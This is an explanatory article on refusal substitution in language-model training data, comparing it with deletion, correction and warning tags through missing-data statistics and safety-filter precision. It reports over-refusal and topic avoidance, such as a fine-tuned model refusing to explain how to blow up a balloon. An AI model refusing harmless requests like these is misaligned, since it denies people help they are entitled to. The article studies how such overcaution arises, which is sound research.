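# Replacing unsafe training examples with refusals: what language models learn about harm

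## What happens to an unsafe training example

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers build one by adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions fit a very large body of existing text. Some of that text is harmful, such as instructions for crimes, hate speech, malware, and requests for such things followed by answers that comply. Developers therefore run safety filters over their data. They can remove the flagged text, rewrite it, or keep a request for harmful help but replace the answer with a refusal. This last treatment, called refusal substitution, looks careful because it removes a harmful answer and adds an example of good behaviour. The model also learns from the new refusal as it does from any other text.

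### How a model learns from text

Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses by far the most text, much of it from the web. The text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss measures how poor the prediction was, and is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. After each batch of text, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the same text would give a slightly lower loss next time.

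A pretrained model continues text, which is a different thing from answering a question, and Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, describe the gap between the two as a fundamental mismatch. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows it. Developers train the model further on requests paired with the answers they would like it to give. If x is the request and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer, the loss on one pair is

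$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The loss is calculated on the answer only. The request shapes the model's predictions of the answer, but how well the model predicts the request itself doesn't affect the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that the model is meant to learn to respond at this stage, and a loss on the prompt can lead it to memorise prompts instead. However, when Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models with different weights on request and answer, the conventional setting did not give the best average score in any of their 15 pairings of model and dataset. It is still the common practice, so in ordinary fine-tuning the model learns from a flagged request only through the answer paired with it.

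Developers usually then train the model on comparisons or scores of its own answers. These later stages can also encourage refusals, but the treatments below act on stored text, so they apply to pretraining and SFT.

### One flagged request, treated five ways

Suppose a fine-tuning dataset contains a request for help getting into a neighbour's locked house while the neighbour is on holiday, followed by working instructions. A filter flags the pair as unsafe. The developer could replace the answer with a canned refusal, which is short, has fixed wording and includes nothing specific to the request. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" as a typical example. The table compares this option with the alternatives.

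| Treatment | What stays in the data | What the model then learns to write after this request |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The request and the instructions | The instructions |
| Delete | Nothing | Nothing in particular, since no example covers the request |
| Substitute a canned refusal | The request and a stock sentence | The stock sentence |
| Correct | The request and a new, safe answer | That entering would be a crime, and whom to call if something in the house seems wrong |
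| Keep with a warning tag | The request, the instructions and a marker for unsafe content | The instructions, with the marker among them |

Deletion differs from the other options because a deleted example contributes nothing to the loss, so it pushes the model neither toward complying with the request nor toward refusing it. If a user later asks about the neighbour's house, the reply will depend on pretraining and on the remaining fine-tuning examples, most of which probably show an assistant doing what the user asked.

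Training on a refusal does make the unsafe answer less likely. The probabilities at any position add up to one, so when training makes "Sorry" a more likely first word after this request, it makes other first words less likely. This lowers the probability of the opening of the burglary instructions, as intended, but also of the opening of any sensible answer to the same request. A correction lowers the probability of the instructions too, but it gives the model something useful to write instead. A refusal is also shorter, which reduces its weight in training when developers average the loss over all answer tokens, as is common. A ten-token refusal then has a thirtieth of the weight of a 300-token answer, although repeating the same sentence word for word in hundreds of examples partly makes up for this.

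In practice, developers usually replace the examples they delete with other text. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic used a classifier to score every document in a pretraining corpus for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They removed the documents that scored above a threshold and trained new models from scratch on the filtered corpus. To make the comparison fair, they drew additional ordinary documents from a larger pool, so that the filtered corpus held as many documents as the unfiltered one. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead, so that the harmless remainder of a document can stay in use.

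Correction can also be applied to web text, which may contain no request to answer. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite harmful or sensitive pages so that they explain their subject and its dangers. In one example, the model turned a bare catalogue page for a souvenir postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation that keeps some of the facts but has a parent explain the picture to a child.

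Adding a warning tag changes an unsafe example the least. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) scatter a special marker through harmful passages, and the model learns to predict the marker like any other piece of text. The harmful passage stays in the training data. Chen and colleagues object to the related practice of labelling text by quality for this reason, because the model still acquires the harmful knowledge and a determined user may still extract it.

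Developers can treat training examples differently depending on how harmful they are. Maini and colleagues graded their web text from 0 to 5 for harm. They left texts graded 0 unchanged, rewrote those graded 1 to 3, and turned those graded 4 or 5 into refusals.

### Substitution in fine-tuning and in pretraining

In fine-tuning, substitution is simple because the data already consist of requests and answers, so developers can keep the request and replace the answer. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how Microsoft did this for its Phi-3 family of small models. The company took public safety datasets and, among other changes, had GPT-4, a larger model, write new responses. Whether this counts as refusal substitution or correction depends on what the new answer contains.

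A pretraining document such as a web page about breaking into houses contains no user or request, so a developer who wants to replace it with a refusal has to invent a conversation. Maini and colleagues did this with their most harmful pages, using a language model to turn each into a dialogue in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines. They call the resulting dataset RefuseWeb. Each dialogue keeps little more than the subject of the original page. Every refusal includes a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request, and some offer an alternative.

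The training stage also changes what the model learns from the pair. Pretraining normally computes the loss on every token, so the model learns to write the harmful request as well as the refusal. Fine-tuning usually computes the loss only on the response, so the model learns to write only the refusal. A fine-tuning example also shows how the assistant behaves in the chat format that users will later see, while a pretraining dialogue is one more document about how people talk to each other. Maini and colleagues made their pretraining dialogues more like conversations between people by replacing the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names and occupations such as student and teacher.

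### Refusals added and refusals substituted

Most published experiments on refusal training start with harmless general-purpose examples and add a separate set of harmful requests paired with refusals, rather than replacing unsafe examples. Kim and Kim add 256 safety examples to 1,024 general ones, and *Think Before Refusal* (2025) adds 200 to 1,800. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), summarising earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that making refusals about 5% of the data is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

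Such experiments are relevant to substitution because their training sets have the same structure. Call the clean part of a dataset C and the flagged part F. A developer who keeps everything trains on both C and F, while one who deletes the flagged examples trains on C alone. Substitution gives a training set of C plus the requests from F, each paired with a refusal. The typical experiment uses C plus refusals to some other collection of requests, S. The loss does not depend on whether a refusal replaced an older answer or was simply added to the dataset.

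The difference is in the requests. Researchers choose those in S carefully; *Think Before Refusal* uses 200, curated to cover the main categories of inappropriate content. A filter selects those in F, so F includes the filter's mistakes. Maini and colleagues set theirs to flag too much rather than miss harmful text, by taking the higher of two classifiers' scores. Researchers also choose the size of S, while the size of F depends on how much the filter flags. Findings about the wording of refusals should therefore carry over reasonably well from added refusals to substituted ones, but findings about which harmless requests are affected, and how many, are much less safe to transfer.

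Some of the clearest evidence on true substitution comes from work on the related problem of stopping models from making up facts. Researchers have tested a language model on a set of training questions, kept the answers to those it got right, and replaced the answers to those it got wrong with "I don't know". In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) report that fine-tuning on the edited data lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 45.05% to 28.57%, because the model now declined many questions it could have answered. Accuracy on a second set, Natural Questions, fell from 24.65% to 15.93%.

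Researchers have proposed two reasons why models fine-tuned to say "I don't know" to questions they can't answer also refuse questions they can. First, when two questions look nearly alike to the model, the edit may replace the answer to one with "I don't know" and leave the other intact, and the model then learns to refuse both. Second, fine-tuning changes what the model knows, so it becomes able to answer some of the questions it is still being trained to refuse. The second cause has no obvious counterpart in safety data, since a request for burglary instructions does not become harmless as training proceeds. The first does, because a filter with a cut-off will also separate requests that look almost the same.

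### What a refusal adds to an absence

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. Kim and Kim fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on data in which the refusals open with a stock apology and then give a rationale. When they asked the model how to blow up a balloon, it opened its reply with an apology, declined to give information on anything that could cause harm, and advised caution when handling balloons. This question is a pseudo-harmful prompt, a harmless request worded like a harmful one, and researchers have built benchmarks out of such prompts.

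Topic avoidance is over-refusal that extends to a whole subject. A model with this fault, trained to refuse questions about break-ins, might also decline to explain which front-door locks insurers prefer. That question doesn't sound like a request for help with a burglary, so tests built from alarming words would miss the failure. This is one reason to distinguish topic avoidance from over-refusal.

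Both faults are failures of generalisation, so the choice between deleting an unsafe example and replacing it with a refusal depends on how each affects the model's responses to requests that were never in its training data. A deleted example can still matter, because the model will handle the missing case by extending whatever the remaining examples have in common. A refusal adds direct evidence about the request, and possibly about its wording, its subject and the sort of assistant that would refuse it.

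In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character it intends for its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that training even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who it is. Their example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this does not serve the person. A model trained on this rule might generalise to being the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the needs of the person it is talking to. They offer this as their present understanding, without an accompanying experiment, and the rule is not a refusal. Still, a stock refusal that gives no reason would seem to invite a similar generalisation.

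*Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024), by contrast, concludes that refusal examples do not cause over-refusal. The paper reports an attempt to avoid over-refusal by training without refusals. The dataset kept its toxic requests and harmful answers, and a modified loss pushed the model away from those answers. The baseline replaced the harmful answers in the same dataset with safe responses. Over-refusal followed the same trend under both methods.

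That result casts doubt on the view that the refusal sentence alone is to blame. But it does not settle whether to replace unsafe examples with refusals or remove them, because both models received a training signal on every toxic request, one through a safe response and the other through a penalty. Testing removal would require another model, trained with the ordinary loss on the same dataset without the toxic requests and their answers.

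## What missing-data theory says about deleting and filling in

When a survey respondent skips the question about income, or an instrument can't detect a very low concentration of arsenic, a statistician can drop the incomplete record or fill the gap with some value, which is called imputation. Replacing an unsafe answer with a canned refusal looks like a crude form of imputation, because the same sentence goes into every gap. Much of what statisticians know about crude imputation applies to refusals. The comparison is limited, though, because a statistician wants the filled-in value to be close to the lost one, while a developer wants the refusal to be nothing like the answer it replaces.

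### Why a value is missing

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin classified missing data by what affects the chance that a value is missing. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (Josse, Prost and Varoquaux, 2019) explains his three classes with a survey of people's ages and incomes in which some incomes are missing.

Suppose a survey records everyone's age, but some people's incomes are missing. The incomes are missing completely at random if the chance of a gap is unrelated to age or income, as when a clerk spills coffee on a few of the forms. They are missing at random if the chance depends only on things the survey did record. For example, older people may be less willing to state their income, but among people of the same age, those who answer earn about as much as those who don't. The incomes are missing not at random if the chance of a gap depends on the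 missing income itself, even after accounting for everything the survey recorded. Rich people may withhold their income because they are rich, for example, which makes the average of the remaining incomes too low.

For a safety filter, the request corresponds to age and the answer to income. A filter that scores only the request makes answers missing at random, because for a given request, its score doesn't depend on the answer. A filter that scores the answer, alone or together with the request, makes answers missing not at random.

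The effect of deletion depends on this difference. Suppose a dataset contains 100 requests for help getting into a neighbour's house, where 60 of the answers give working instructions and 40 suggest phoning the neighbour. A filter that scores answers and catches all the instructions leaves only the 40 safe answers. A filter that scores only requests might also flag 60 of the 100, because of how users happened to word them. It would remove about 36 sets of instructions and 24 safe answers, and 60% of the remaining answers would still be instructions. This filter shrinks the training set without making the remaining answers any safer, unless it flags every request of this kind. A developer filtering for safety therefore wants deletion to depend on the content of the answer, even though gaps that depend on the hidden value are the hardest kind to deal with in a survey.

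The remaining data don't show which sort of filter produced them. *Analysis of self-report and biochemically verified tobacco abstinence outcomes with missing data* describes it as well known that observed data alone cannot distinguish data missing at random from data missing not at random. A developer who kept the flagged examples can inspect them, but they aren't available to someone who downloads only the filtered dataset.

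### What the model fits after each treatment

Write p(x) for the share of request x in the original data, and p(y | x) for the distribution of the answers that follow it. Let r(x, y) be the probability that the filter flags the pair. Averaging over the answers gives the swap rate, the probability that an example with request x loses its answer:

$$e(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

The mean of e(x) over all requests, written ē, is the share of the dataset that the filter flags. If a filter scores only the request and always gives the same result for the same text, the swap rate for any exact wording is 0 or 1. The rate can fall between 0 and 1 when the filter also scores the answer, or when x stands for a group of similar requests that the model treats alike.

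Training moves the model toward whatever distribution of answers its data contain. If q(y | x) is that distribution and m(y | x) is the model's own, the average loss on request x is

$$-\sum_y q(y \mid x)\, \log m(y \mid x)$$

which is smallest when m equals q. To find out what a treatment teaches, then, it is enough to work out q.

Start with deletion. Examples with request x that survive the filter make up a share p(x)(1 − e(x)) of the original data. All surviving examples together make up 1 − ē. Dividing one by the other gives the new share of request x:

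$$p_{\text{del}}(x) = \frac{p(x)\,(1-e(x))}{1-\bar e}$$

The answers that remain have the distribution

$$p(y \mid x, \text{kept}) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,(1-r(x,y))}{1-e(x)}$$

If the filter scores only the request, r(x, y) equals e(x) for every answer, so the two factors cancel and the model fits the original p(y | x). This matches an older result cited by Josse and colleagues: when missingness doesn't depend on the outcome, an analyst can drop incomplete records and still estimate regression coefficients without bias. Filtering still changes how common each request is, which matters somewhat in practice because a model that can't fit everything well will fit frequent requests better than rare ones. Adding more unflagged text, as Chen and colleagues did, restores the dataset's size but not the original shares of requests. Where e(x) = 1, no examples are left to fit, and the formula for the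 answers becomes zero divided by zero.

Substitution keeps every request, so p(x) stays as it was. Among the examples with request x, a share 1 − e(x) keeps its answers and a share e(x) now carries the refusal sentence s. The model therefore fits a mixture:

$$q_{\text{sub}}(y \mid x) = (1-e(x))\, p(y \mid x, \text{kept}) + e(x)\,\mathbf{1}[y=s]$$

The last factor is 1 when the answer is the refusal sentence and 0 otherwise. The table gives the results of both formulas for a request with 1,000 examples, in a dataset where the filter flags 5% of all examples and the kept answers contain no refusals.

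| Swap rate e(x) | Examples left after deletion | Share of the data after deletion, relative to before | What the model fits after deletion | What the model fits after substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 950 | 1.00 | Kept answers | 95% kept answers, 5% refusal |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.53 | Kept answers | 50% kept answers, 50% refusal |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Nothing | 100% refusal |

At a swap rate of 0.05, deletion has very little effect. The model trains on 950 examples instead of 1,000, and the request's share of the data stays the same because the filter flags this request as often as the average one. Substitution is worse if the request is harmless. A model that fits its data perfectly will refuse one user in twenty, and more data of the same kind would only make it match that rate more closely.

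If the fitted model gives refusal a probability of 0.5 and samples its answers from its own probabilities, it refuses half the time. Many systems favour the most likely next word, which could push the refusal rate much higher, because half the probability is on a single refusal sentence and the rest is spread over many answers with different openings.

Substitution and deletion differ most at a swap rate of 1, where substitution consistently teaches the model to refuse the request and deletion teaches it nothing about the request.

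### When filling in a constant does no harm

Statisticians have long warned against filling every gap in a variable with one constant, such as the average of the observed values. Josse and colleagues explain that this distorts the distribution of the data and pulls the correlation between two variables toward zero. The correlation weakens because the filled-in value is the same whatever the other variable does. Using a constant also makes the results look more certain than they are, because later analysis treats the filled-in values as real measurements.

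Josse and colleagues proved that filling gaps with a constant can be harmless when the aim is to predict an outcome, but one of their examples shows why the procedure matters. An input X is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the outcome is X² plus some noise, and half of the inputs are missing completely at random. The best prediction for a record without its input is 1/3, the average of X². If an analyst trains a predictor on complete records and then fills each gap with the average input, 0.5, the predictor will give 0.25 instead.

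If the gaps in the training data are also filled with 0.5, nearly every record with that value is a filled-in one, because almost no genuine input is exactly 0.5. The average outcome of those records is 1/3, so a flexible enough learner will predict 1/3 when the input is exactly 0.5 and X² everywhere else. The constant now serves as a label for "missing" rather than a guess about the missing input, and its precise value hardly matters as long as the analyst uses the same one when training the model and when applying it.

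Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet (2021), in *Beyond Impute-Then-Regress*, turn this into an exact condition. Let η be the probability that the input is missing, given the other inputs, and let π be the probability that it is present and happens to equal the constant. Among records that show the constant, the share that are really gaps is

$$\alpha = \frac{\eta}{\eta + \pi}$$

With unlimited data, the learner's prediction for such a record is a weighted average of the typical outcome for records with gaps (weight α) and the typical outcome for records that genuinely have this value (weight 1 − α). The prediction is optimal for records with gaps only if α = 1, which means the learner can always tell a filled-in value from a real one.

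Filling in missing values is easy to get wrong when the data are categories. An analyst might fill gaps in a column of occupations with the most common occupation. If 20% of the entries are missing and another 40% are "teacher", then a third of the "teacher" entries after filling were originally missing (α = 0.2/0.6), and the learner can't tell teachers from people who left the question blank. Adding a new category called "missing" avoids this. In tests on 41 datasets, Bertsimas and colleagues found that filling in the most common category lowered average accuracy by 0.03 to 0.06 when they generated the outcomes artificially. They found no significant effect with the real outcomes, which were available for 35 of the datasets, so the theoretical loss may be small in practice.

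They conclude more generally that an imputed value should be as close as possible to the lost one when the goal is to estimate a quantity such as a regression coefficient, but as conspicuous as possible when the goal is prediction.

*What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to any number of incomplete inputs, almost any way of filling them in, and every missing-data mechanism, including data missing not at random. The proof still depends on being able to work out which inputs were missing. It also assumes unlimited data and a learner that can fit any function, and the function may be hard to fit. In the example above, it jumps from about 0.25 to 1/3 and back at a single point. Even if the outcome depends linearly on d inputs, filling gaps with constants can break the best predictor into 2ᵈ separate linear pieces,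 or 1,024 for ten inputs.

### Why a replaced answer is different

All of these theorems concern missing inputs. Josse and colleagues assume that the outcome is always observed, and Bertsimas and colleagues remark that it cannot be missing in their setting. Refusal substitution instead keeps the input and replaces the outcome.

The reassuring half of the theory depends on that assumption. In the example with X², the learner learned to predict correctly for incomplete records because those records still had their true outcomes. After substitution, the refusal is the only answer paired with a flagged request, so the loss is lowest when the model predicts a refusal with probability e(x). A larger model or dataset will bring the prediction closer to e(x), but that doesn't help if e(x) is the wrong probability.

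Recognising the filled-in values also helps less here. Suppose the canned sentence also appears in 2% of the kept answers, because some assistants in the original data used it. At a swap rate of 0.05, the developer substituted 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02), or about 72%, of the answers containing it. If the sentence appears in none of the kept answers, the share is 100%, and a developer who changes their mind can find and remove every substituted refusal. But the model can't use this clue when it answers a user, because the clue is in the answer, which the model has to produce from the request. The theorems require the mark to be part of the input, as some tags for replaced text are.

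The theory's discouraging results carry over to refusals more easily than its encouraging ones. Replacing outcomes with a constant weakens the relationship between input and outcome, much as replacing inputs with a constant does. In the mixture formula, only the share 1 − e(x) of the answers still depends on what the user asked.

### Readings below a detection limit

Laboratory instruments can't reliably measure concentrations below a detection limit, so laboratories report such readings as, for example, "less than 2". According to Helsel (2006), in *Fabricating data*, environmental chemists most commonly replace these readings with a fraction of the limit, often one half. He considers this generally unacceptable in scientific research because it can hide real patterns and create false ones.

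*Two Things I've Learned in 43 Years of Environmental Statistics* (Helsel, 2022) shows how replacing readings below a limit with half that limit distorts results. In one dataset, 60% of the readings fell below a limit of 2, and replacing them with 1 lowered the standard deviation from 1.02 to 0.84. In another, with limits of 3 and 1, the substituted readings formed flat lines at 1.5 and 0.5, and the correlation between the variables fell from 0.81 to 0.55. Helsel also cites a 2003 study by Thompson and Nelson on the case closest to refusal substitution, where the values below the limit are in a regression's outcome variable. Substituting half the limit made the slopes too close to zero and the standard errors too small, so the estimates looked more precise than they were.

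His most dramatic example is less clear-cut. He compared concentrations of a pesticide in pollen at two stages of crop growth. After substitution, a t-test, which compares averages, gave a p-value of 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. A rank-based test without substitution gave 2 × 10⁻¹³. Some of that gap probably comes from the change of test. Earlier in the same talk, in an example with no substituted values, a t-test missed a difference in molybdenum levels (p = 0.14) that a rank-based test detected (p = 0.01).

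Helsel's most useful idea for this question is the invasive pattern, a pattern that substitution adds to the data. As a laboratory buys better instruments over twenty years, its detection limits fall. If an analyst replaces every low reading from a river with half the limit, those values fall too, and a statistical test may find a downward trend that comes from the laboratory, even though the river hasn't changed. Substituting refusals can introduce a pattern in the same way, because e(x) depends on the filter as much as on the requests. If the filter is stricter about medicine than about cookery, the model learns that difference in strictness from the substituted refusals.

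Antweiler and Taylor (2008), in *Evaluation of Statistical Treatments of Left-Censored Environmental Data*, partly defend substitution. They used 44 datasets from about 5,000 samples of water, sediment, and plant and animal tissue, which a laboratory had analysed with two instruments. Where the less sensitive instrument reported a reading only as below its limit, the more sensitive one supplied the true value. Replacing those readings with half the limit gave a mean within 5% of the true one in 23 (72%) of the 32 datasets where fewer than 70% of readings were below the limit. The best method overall, which uses only the ranks of the readings, did so in 78%. Substituting zero or the full limit was among the worst options. When more than 70% of readings were below the limit, no method worked well.

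Antweiler and Taylor disagree with Helsel less than it seems. They tested only summaries of a single variable, such as its mean and spread, while the worst damage in Helsel's examples is to relationships between variables. Helsel also accepts that substituting half the detection limit can give a reasonable mean when there is only one limit. This works because half the limit is near the middle of the range where the lost readings must have been. A refusal lacks this advantage because it isn't meant to resemble the answer it replaces.

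This literature doesn't recommend deletion either. In a memo introducing *Recommended Techniques for Interpretation of Censored Data*, Helsel advises against both substituting arbitrary values and deleting readings below the limit. Low readings are missing because they are low, so deleting them makes a river look dirtier than it is. Deleting unsafe answers also distorts the picture of the original data, but in that case the developer wants the distortion.

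### Counting the missing as smokers

Trials of methods for quitting smoking usually contact participants some months later to ask whether they still smoke. Many never reply, and researchers commonly count them all as smokers. The Russell Standard, a set of rules for such trials, requires this. *A general method for handling missing binary outcome data* estimates from an informal review that around 80% of trial reports follow this practice. An analysis can combine it with more careful methods. *Cost–utility analysis of provision of e‐cigarette starter kits for smoking cessation* counts missing smoking outcomes as failures to quit, but fills gaps in other follow-up data by multiple imputation, which draws several plausible values for each gap so that the results reflect the uncertainty.

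This parallels the canned refusal more closely than the chemical readings do, because the missing value is a categorical outcome and the analyst replaces it with whichever category seems more cautious. The usual argument for doing so is that people who have quit are keen to say so, while people who have failed are embarrassed.

Jackson, Mason and colleagues (2012), in *An exploration of the missing data mechanism*, tested the assumption on the iQuit trial, which compared online advice tailored to each smoker with generic advice. Of 1,758 participants, 1,036 gave no final answer. Of the 722 who answered, 162 had abstained for three months. The researchers had recorded how many times they tried to reach each person, up to ten phone calls and then an email, and used this to estimate how quitting was related to replying. They found weak evidence that quitters replied more often, and estimated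 that between 14% and 19% of the missing participants were not smoking.

Deletion, which drops the missing participants, gives a quit rate of 162 in 722, or 22%. Substituting the cautious default, which counts them all as smokers, gives 162 in 1,758, or 9%. If 14% to 19% of the missing participants had quit, the rate for the whole trial was between about 17% and 20%, so the deletion figure is somewhat too high and the substitution figure is roughly half the likely rate. That estimate relies on a statistical model and on people's own reports, but replies from the few participants who were hard to reach also suggest that some of the missing had quit. In the largest such group, 925 people received an email after one failed phone call. Only 69 answered, but 30 of them had quit.

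Counting people who don't reply as smokers isn't reliably cautious about whether a treatment works, either. If 20% of smokers quit in each of two groups of 100, and quitting has no effect on whether people reply, researchers who reach 90 people in one group and 60 in the other will hear from about 18 quitters and 12 quitters. Counting everyone else as a smoker gives quit rates of 18% and 12%, so one treatment looks 50% more effective even though the groups differed only in how many people replied. Among the people who replied, the rate is 20% in both groups. Jackson and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the assumption is as likely to exaggerate a treatment's effect as to understate it, compared with dropping the missing cases.

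Hedeker, Mermelstein and Demirtas (2007), in *Analysis of binary outcomes with missing data*, show how much a conclusion can depend on assumptions about missing data. They reanalysed a study of 489 smokers that had added group meetings to a television programme and self-help materials. When they counted every missing person as a smoker, the meetings appeared to help. When they assumed a weaker link between being missing and smoking, the benefit remained only if the odds of smoking were five times as high among the missing as among those who replied (an odds ratio of 5), a value they call extreme.

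A canned refusal appeals to developers for much the same reason the smoking rule appeals to researchers. It looks like the safer entry in any single doubtful case. But using it throughout a dataset amounts to a systematic claim, which may be false.

### Where a refusal stops being an imputation

The measure used so far, how well a treatment preserves the original answers, is wrong for requests that really are harmful, because the developer wants to get rid of those answers. When a person's smoking status is missing, the analyst's entry is right or wrong because the person either smoked or didn't. But when a developer replaces burglary instructions with a refusal, the refusal is a deliberately chosen label, so it isn't an error for it to differ from the lost answer.

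The ideal swap rate e(x) in the mixture formula therefore depends on whether the request deserves a refusal. If it does, the ideal rate is 1, because at any lower rate some examples still carry whatever the filter let through. If the request deserves help, the ideal rate is 0, and e(x) is the share of examples that teach the wrong thing. The smoking and detection-limit cases are good guides only to requests that deserve help. These include harmless questions that a filter flags because someone answered them abusively. A good answer was possible, so putting a refusal in its place is an error, like recording someone as a smoker when they had quit and changed their phone number.

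If a developer says that the model is only learning which requests the filter flags, every substituted refusal is correct by definition. *A general method for handling missing binary outcome data* describes the equivalent move in smoking trials, which is to redefine the outcome as "either smoking or missing". This avoids any assumptions about the people who didn't reply, but according to the paper, the trial then answers a question of little clinical interest, because the health benefit comes from quitting whether or not anyone reports it. Similarly, a user with a harmless question doesn't much care whether the filter would have flagged it.

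Developers also have an advantage over most statisticians because the missing values usually still exist. Antweiler and Taylor needed a second instrument to find out what the first had missed. A developer can have people read a sample of flagged examples to estimate how many of the requests deserved a refusal. This would show, before training, how e(x) divides between intended refusals and mistakes.

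The formulas are also limited because they treat each request separately. They predict no refusals where e(x) = 0 and make no prediction about deletion where e(x) = 1. But a language model uses the same parameters for every request, so training it to refuse one changes its response probabilities for others, including harmless requests that the filter never flagged.

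## When the refusal is attached to the wrong request

Refusal substitution is appropriate only when the flagged example contains a request that should be refused. Many flagged examples don't, partly because filters make mistakes and partly because a harmless question can receive a harmful answer.

### Three reasons for a flag

A filter may flag an example because the request is harmful, as when someone asks how to get into a neighbour's locked house. It may also flag a harmless request that received a harmful answer, as when someone asks how to keep an eye on the house while the neighbour is away and the answer explains how to force the back window. Or it may flag an example where both the request and the answer are harmless. A question about which locks resist burglars, with a sensible answer, could set off a filter that is sensitive to the word "burglar".

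Filters that judge answers can also make mistakes because of the request. *ForeSight* (2026) presents a detector for harmful model output and lists safe or evasive answers to sensitive requests among its false alarms. Replacing a safe answer with a refusal does little damage if the request was harmful, but if it was only sensitive, such as a question about the signs of an overdose, the model learns to refuse instead of learning from a good answer.

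Suppose a dataset has 1,000 requests on one topic, and a filter flags 200 of them. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Examples | Number | After deletion | After refusal substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 120 | Gone | Correct refusal |
| Harmless request, harmful answer | 50 | Gone | Wrong refusal |
| Harmless request and answer, flagged by mistake | 30 | Gone | Wrong refusal |
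| Harmless request and answer, not flagged | 800 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Substitution attaches a refusal to 80 of the 880 harmless requests, so the average swap rate e(x) for harmless requests on the topic is 9.1%. A model that can't tell those 80 from the other 800 will fit the data best by refusing one harmless request in eleven. Deletion removes the same 80 examples, so it doesn't teach the model to refuse those requests. Only 30 of the deleted answers to them were good, and the other 50 were harmful. But deletion also removes all 120 harmful requests, so the model gets no practice in refusing those.

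The filter did well at flagging harm, since 170 of its 200 flags (85%) mark something harmful. But only 120 of the 200 refusals (60%) are correct. Even a perfect filter would leave 50 wrong refusals, because it would still flag the 50 harmless questions that have harmful answers.

Scoring the request and the answer separately would fix most of this. The developer could then replace the answer with a refusal only when the request is harmful, and delete or correct the example when only the answer is harmful. Suitable tools exist. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), for example, evaluates a family of safety filters on requests and on answers as separate tasks.

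### How accurate filters are

Developers often summarise a filter's accuracy with its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall (R) is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when precision and recall are both high.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic compared several ways of detecting weapons information before removing it from their corpus. Prompting a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave the best F1 score, 0.96. They scanned the corpus with a much smaller fine-tuned model, which scored 0.94, because running the large model on everything would have cost too much.

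Both scores come from synthetic documents. The harmless ones were a model's answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and the harmful ones were answers to questions about dangerous knowledge. Real web pages are more varied. When Chen and colleagues added the large model as a second step in filtering the real corpus, the newly trained model did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained without filtering, although they wanted it to do worse. They suggest this happened because real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. They also read samples of the flagged text and found that it matched what they meant to remove, though they don't say how many.

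An F1 score also depends on how much of the test set is harmful. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, give an extreme example from a Polish benchmark in which 97% of the texts concern crime. A filter that labels every text as crime scores 0.910. When they used this benchmark to choose the cut-offs for their own filter, the filter flagged every safe text as crime. A developer who relied on such a filter for refusal substitution would train a model to refuse everything.

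Most training text is harmless, which creates the reverse problem. If h is the share of text that is harmful and f is the share of harmless text that the filter wrongly flags, then

$$P = \frac{hR}{hR + (1-h)f}$$

Suppose a filter catches 94% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 6% of harmless ones. On a test set that is half harmful, its precision and F1 are both 0.94. In a set of 100,000 documents of which 1,000 are harmful, it catches 940 of the harmful documents but also flags 5,940 of the 99,000 harmless ones, so its precision falls to about 0.14. If a developer replaced every flagged text with a refusal, wrong refusals would outnumber right ones by more than six to one.

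The same effect appears with real requests. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) tested filters on 3,000 prompts from Polish users. One filter, HerBERT-PL-Guard, wrongly flagged only 4.70% of the harmless prompts, yet just 31.55% of its flags were correct. Meta's Llama Guard 3 has a reported F1 of 0.939 on English answers, but only 13.62% of its flags were correct in this test. For the smallest Qwen3Guard model, the figure was 11.36%, although its family leads on 8 of 14 English benchmarks according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*.

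Rarity probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The language was different, and Wróbel and colleagues counted only five kinds of harm, so a flag for something like copyright could have been marked as an error. Their own filter had the highest precision, 77.65%, partly because a stricter cut-off for crime nearly halved its false alarms, from 1.20% to 0.63% of harmless prompts. But the same change lowered its recall on the crime-heavy benchmark from 70.2% to 55.7%.

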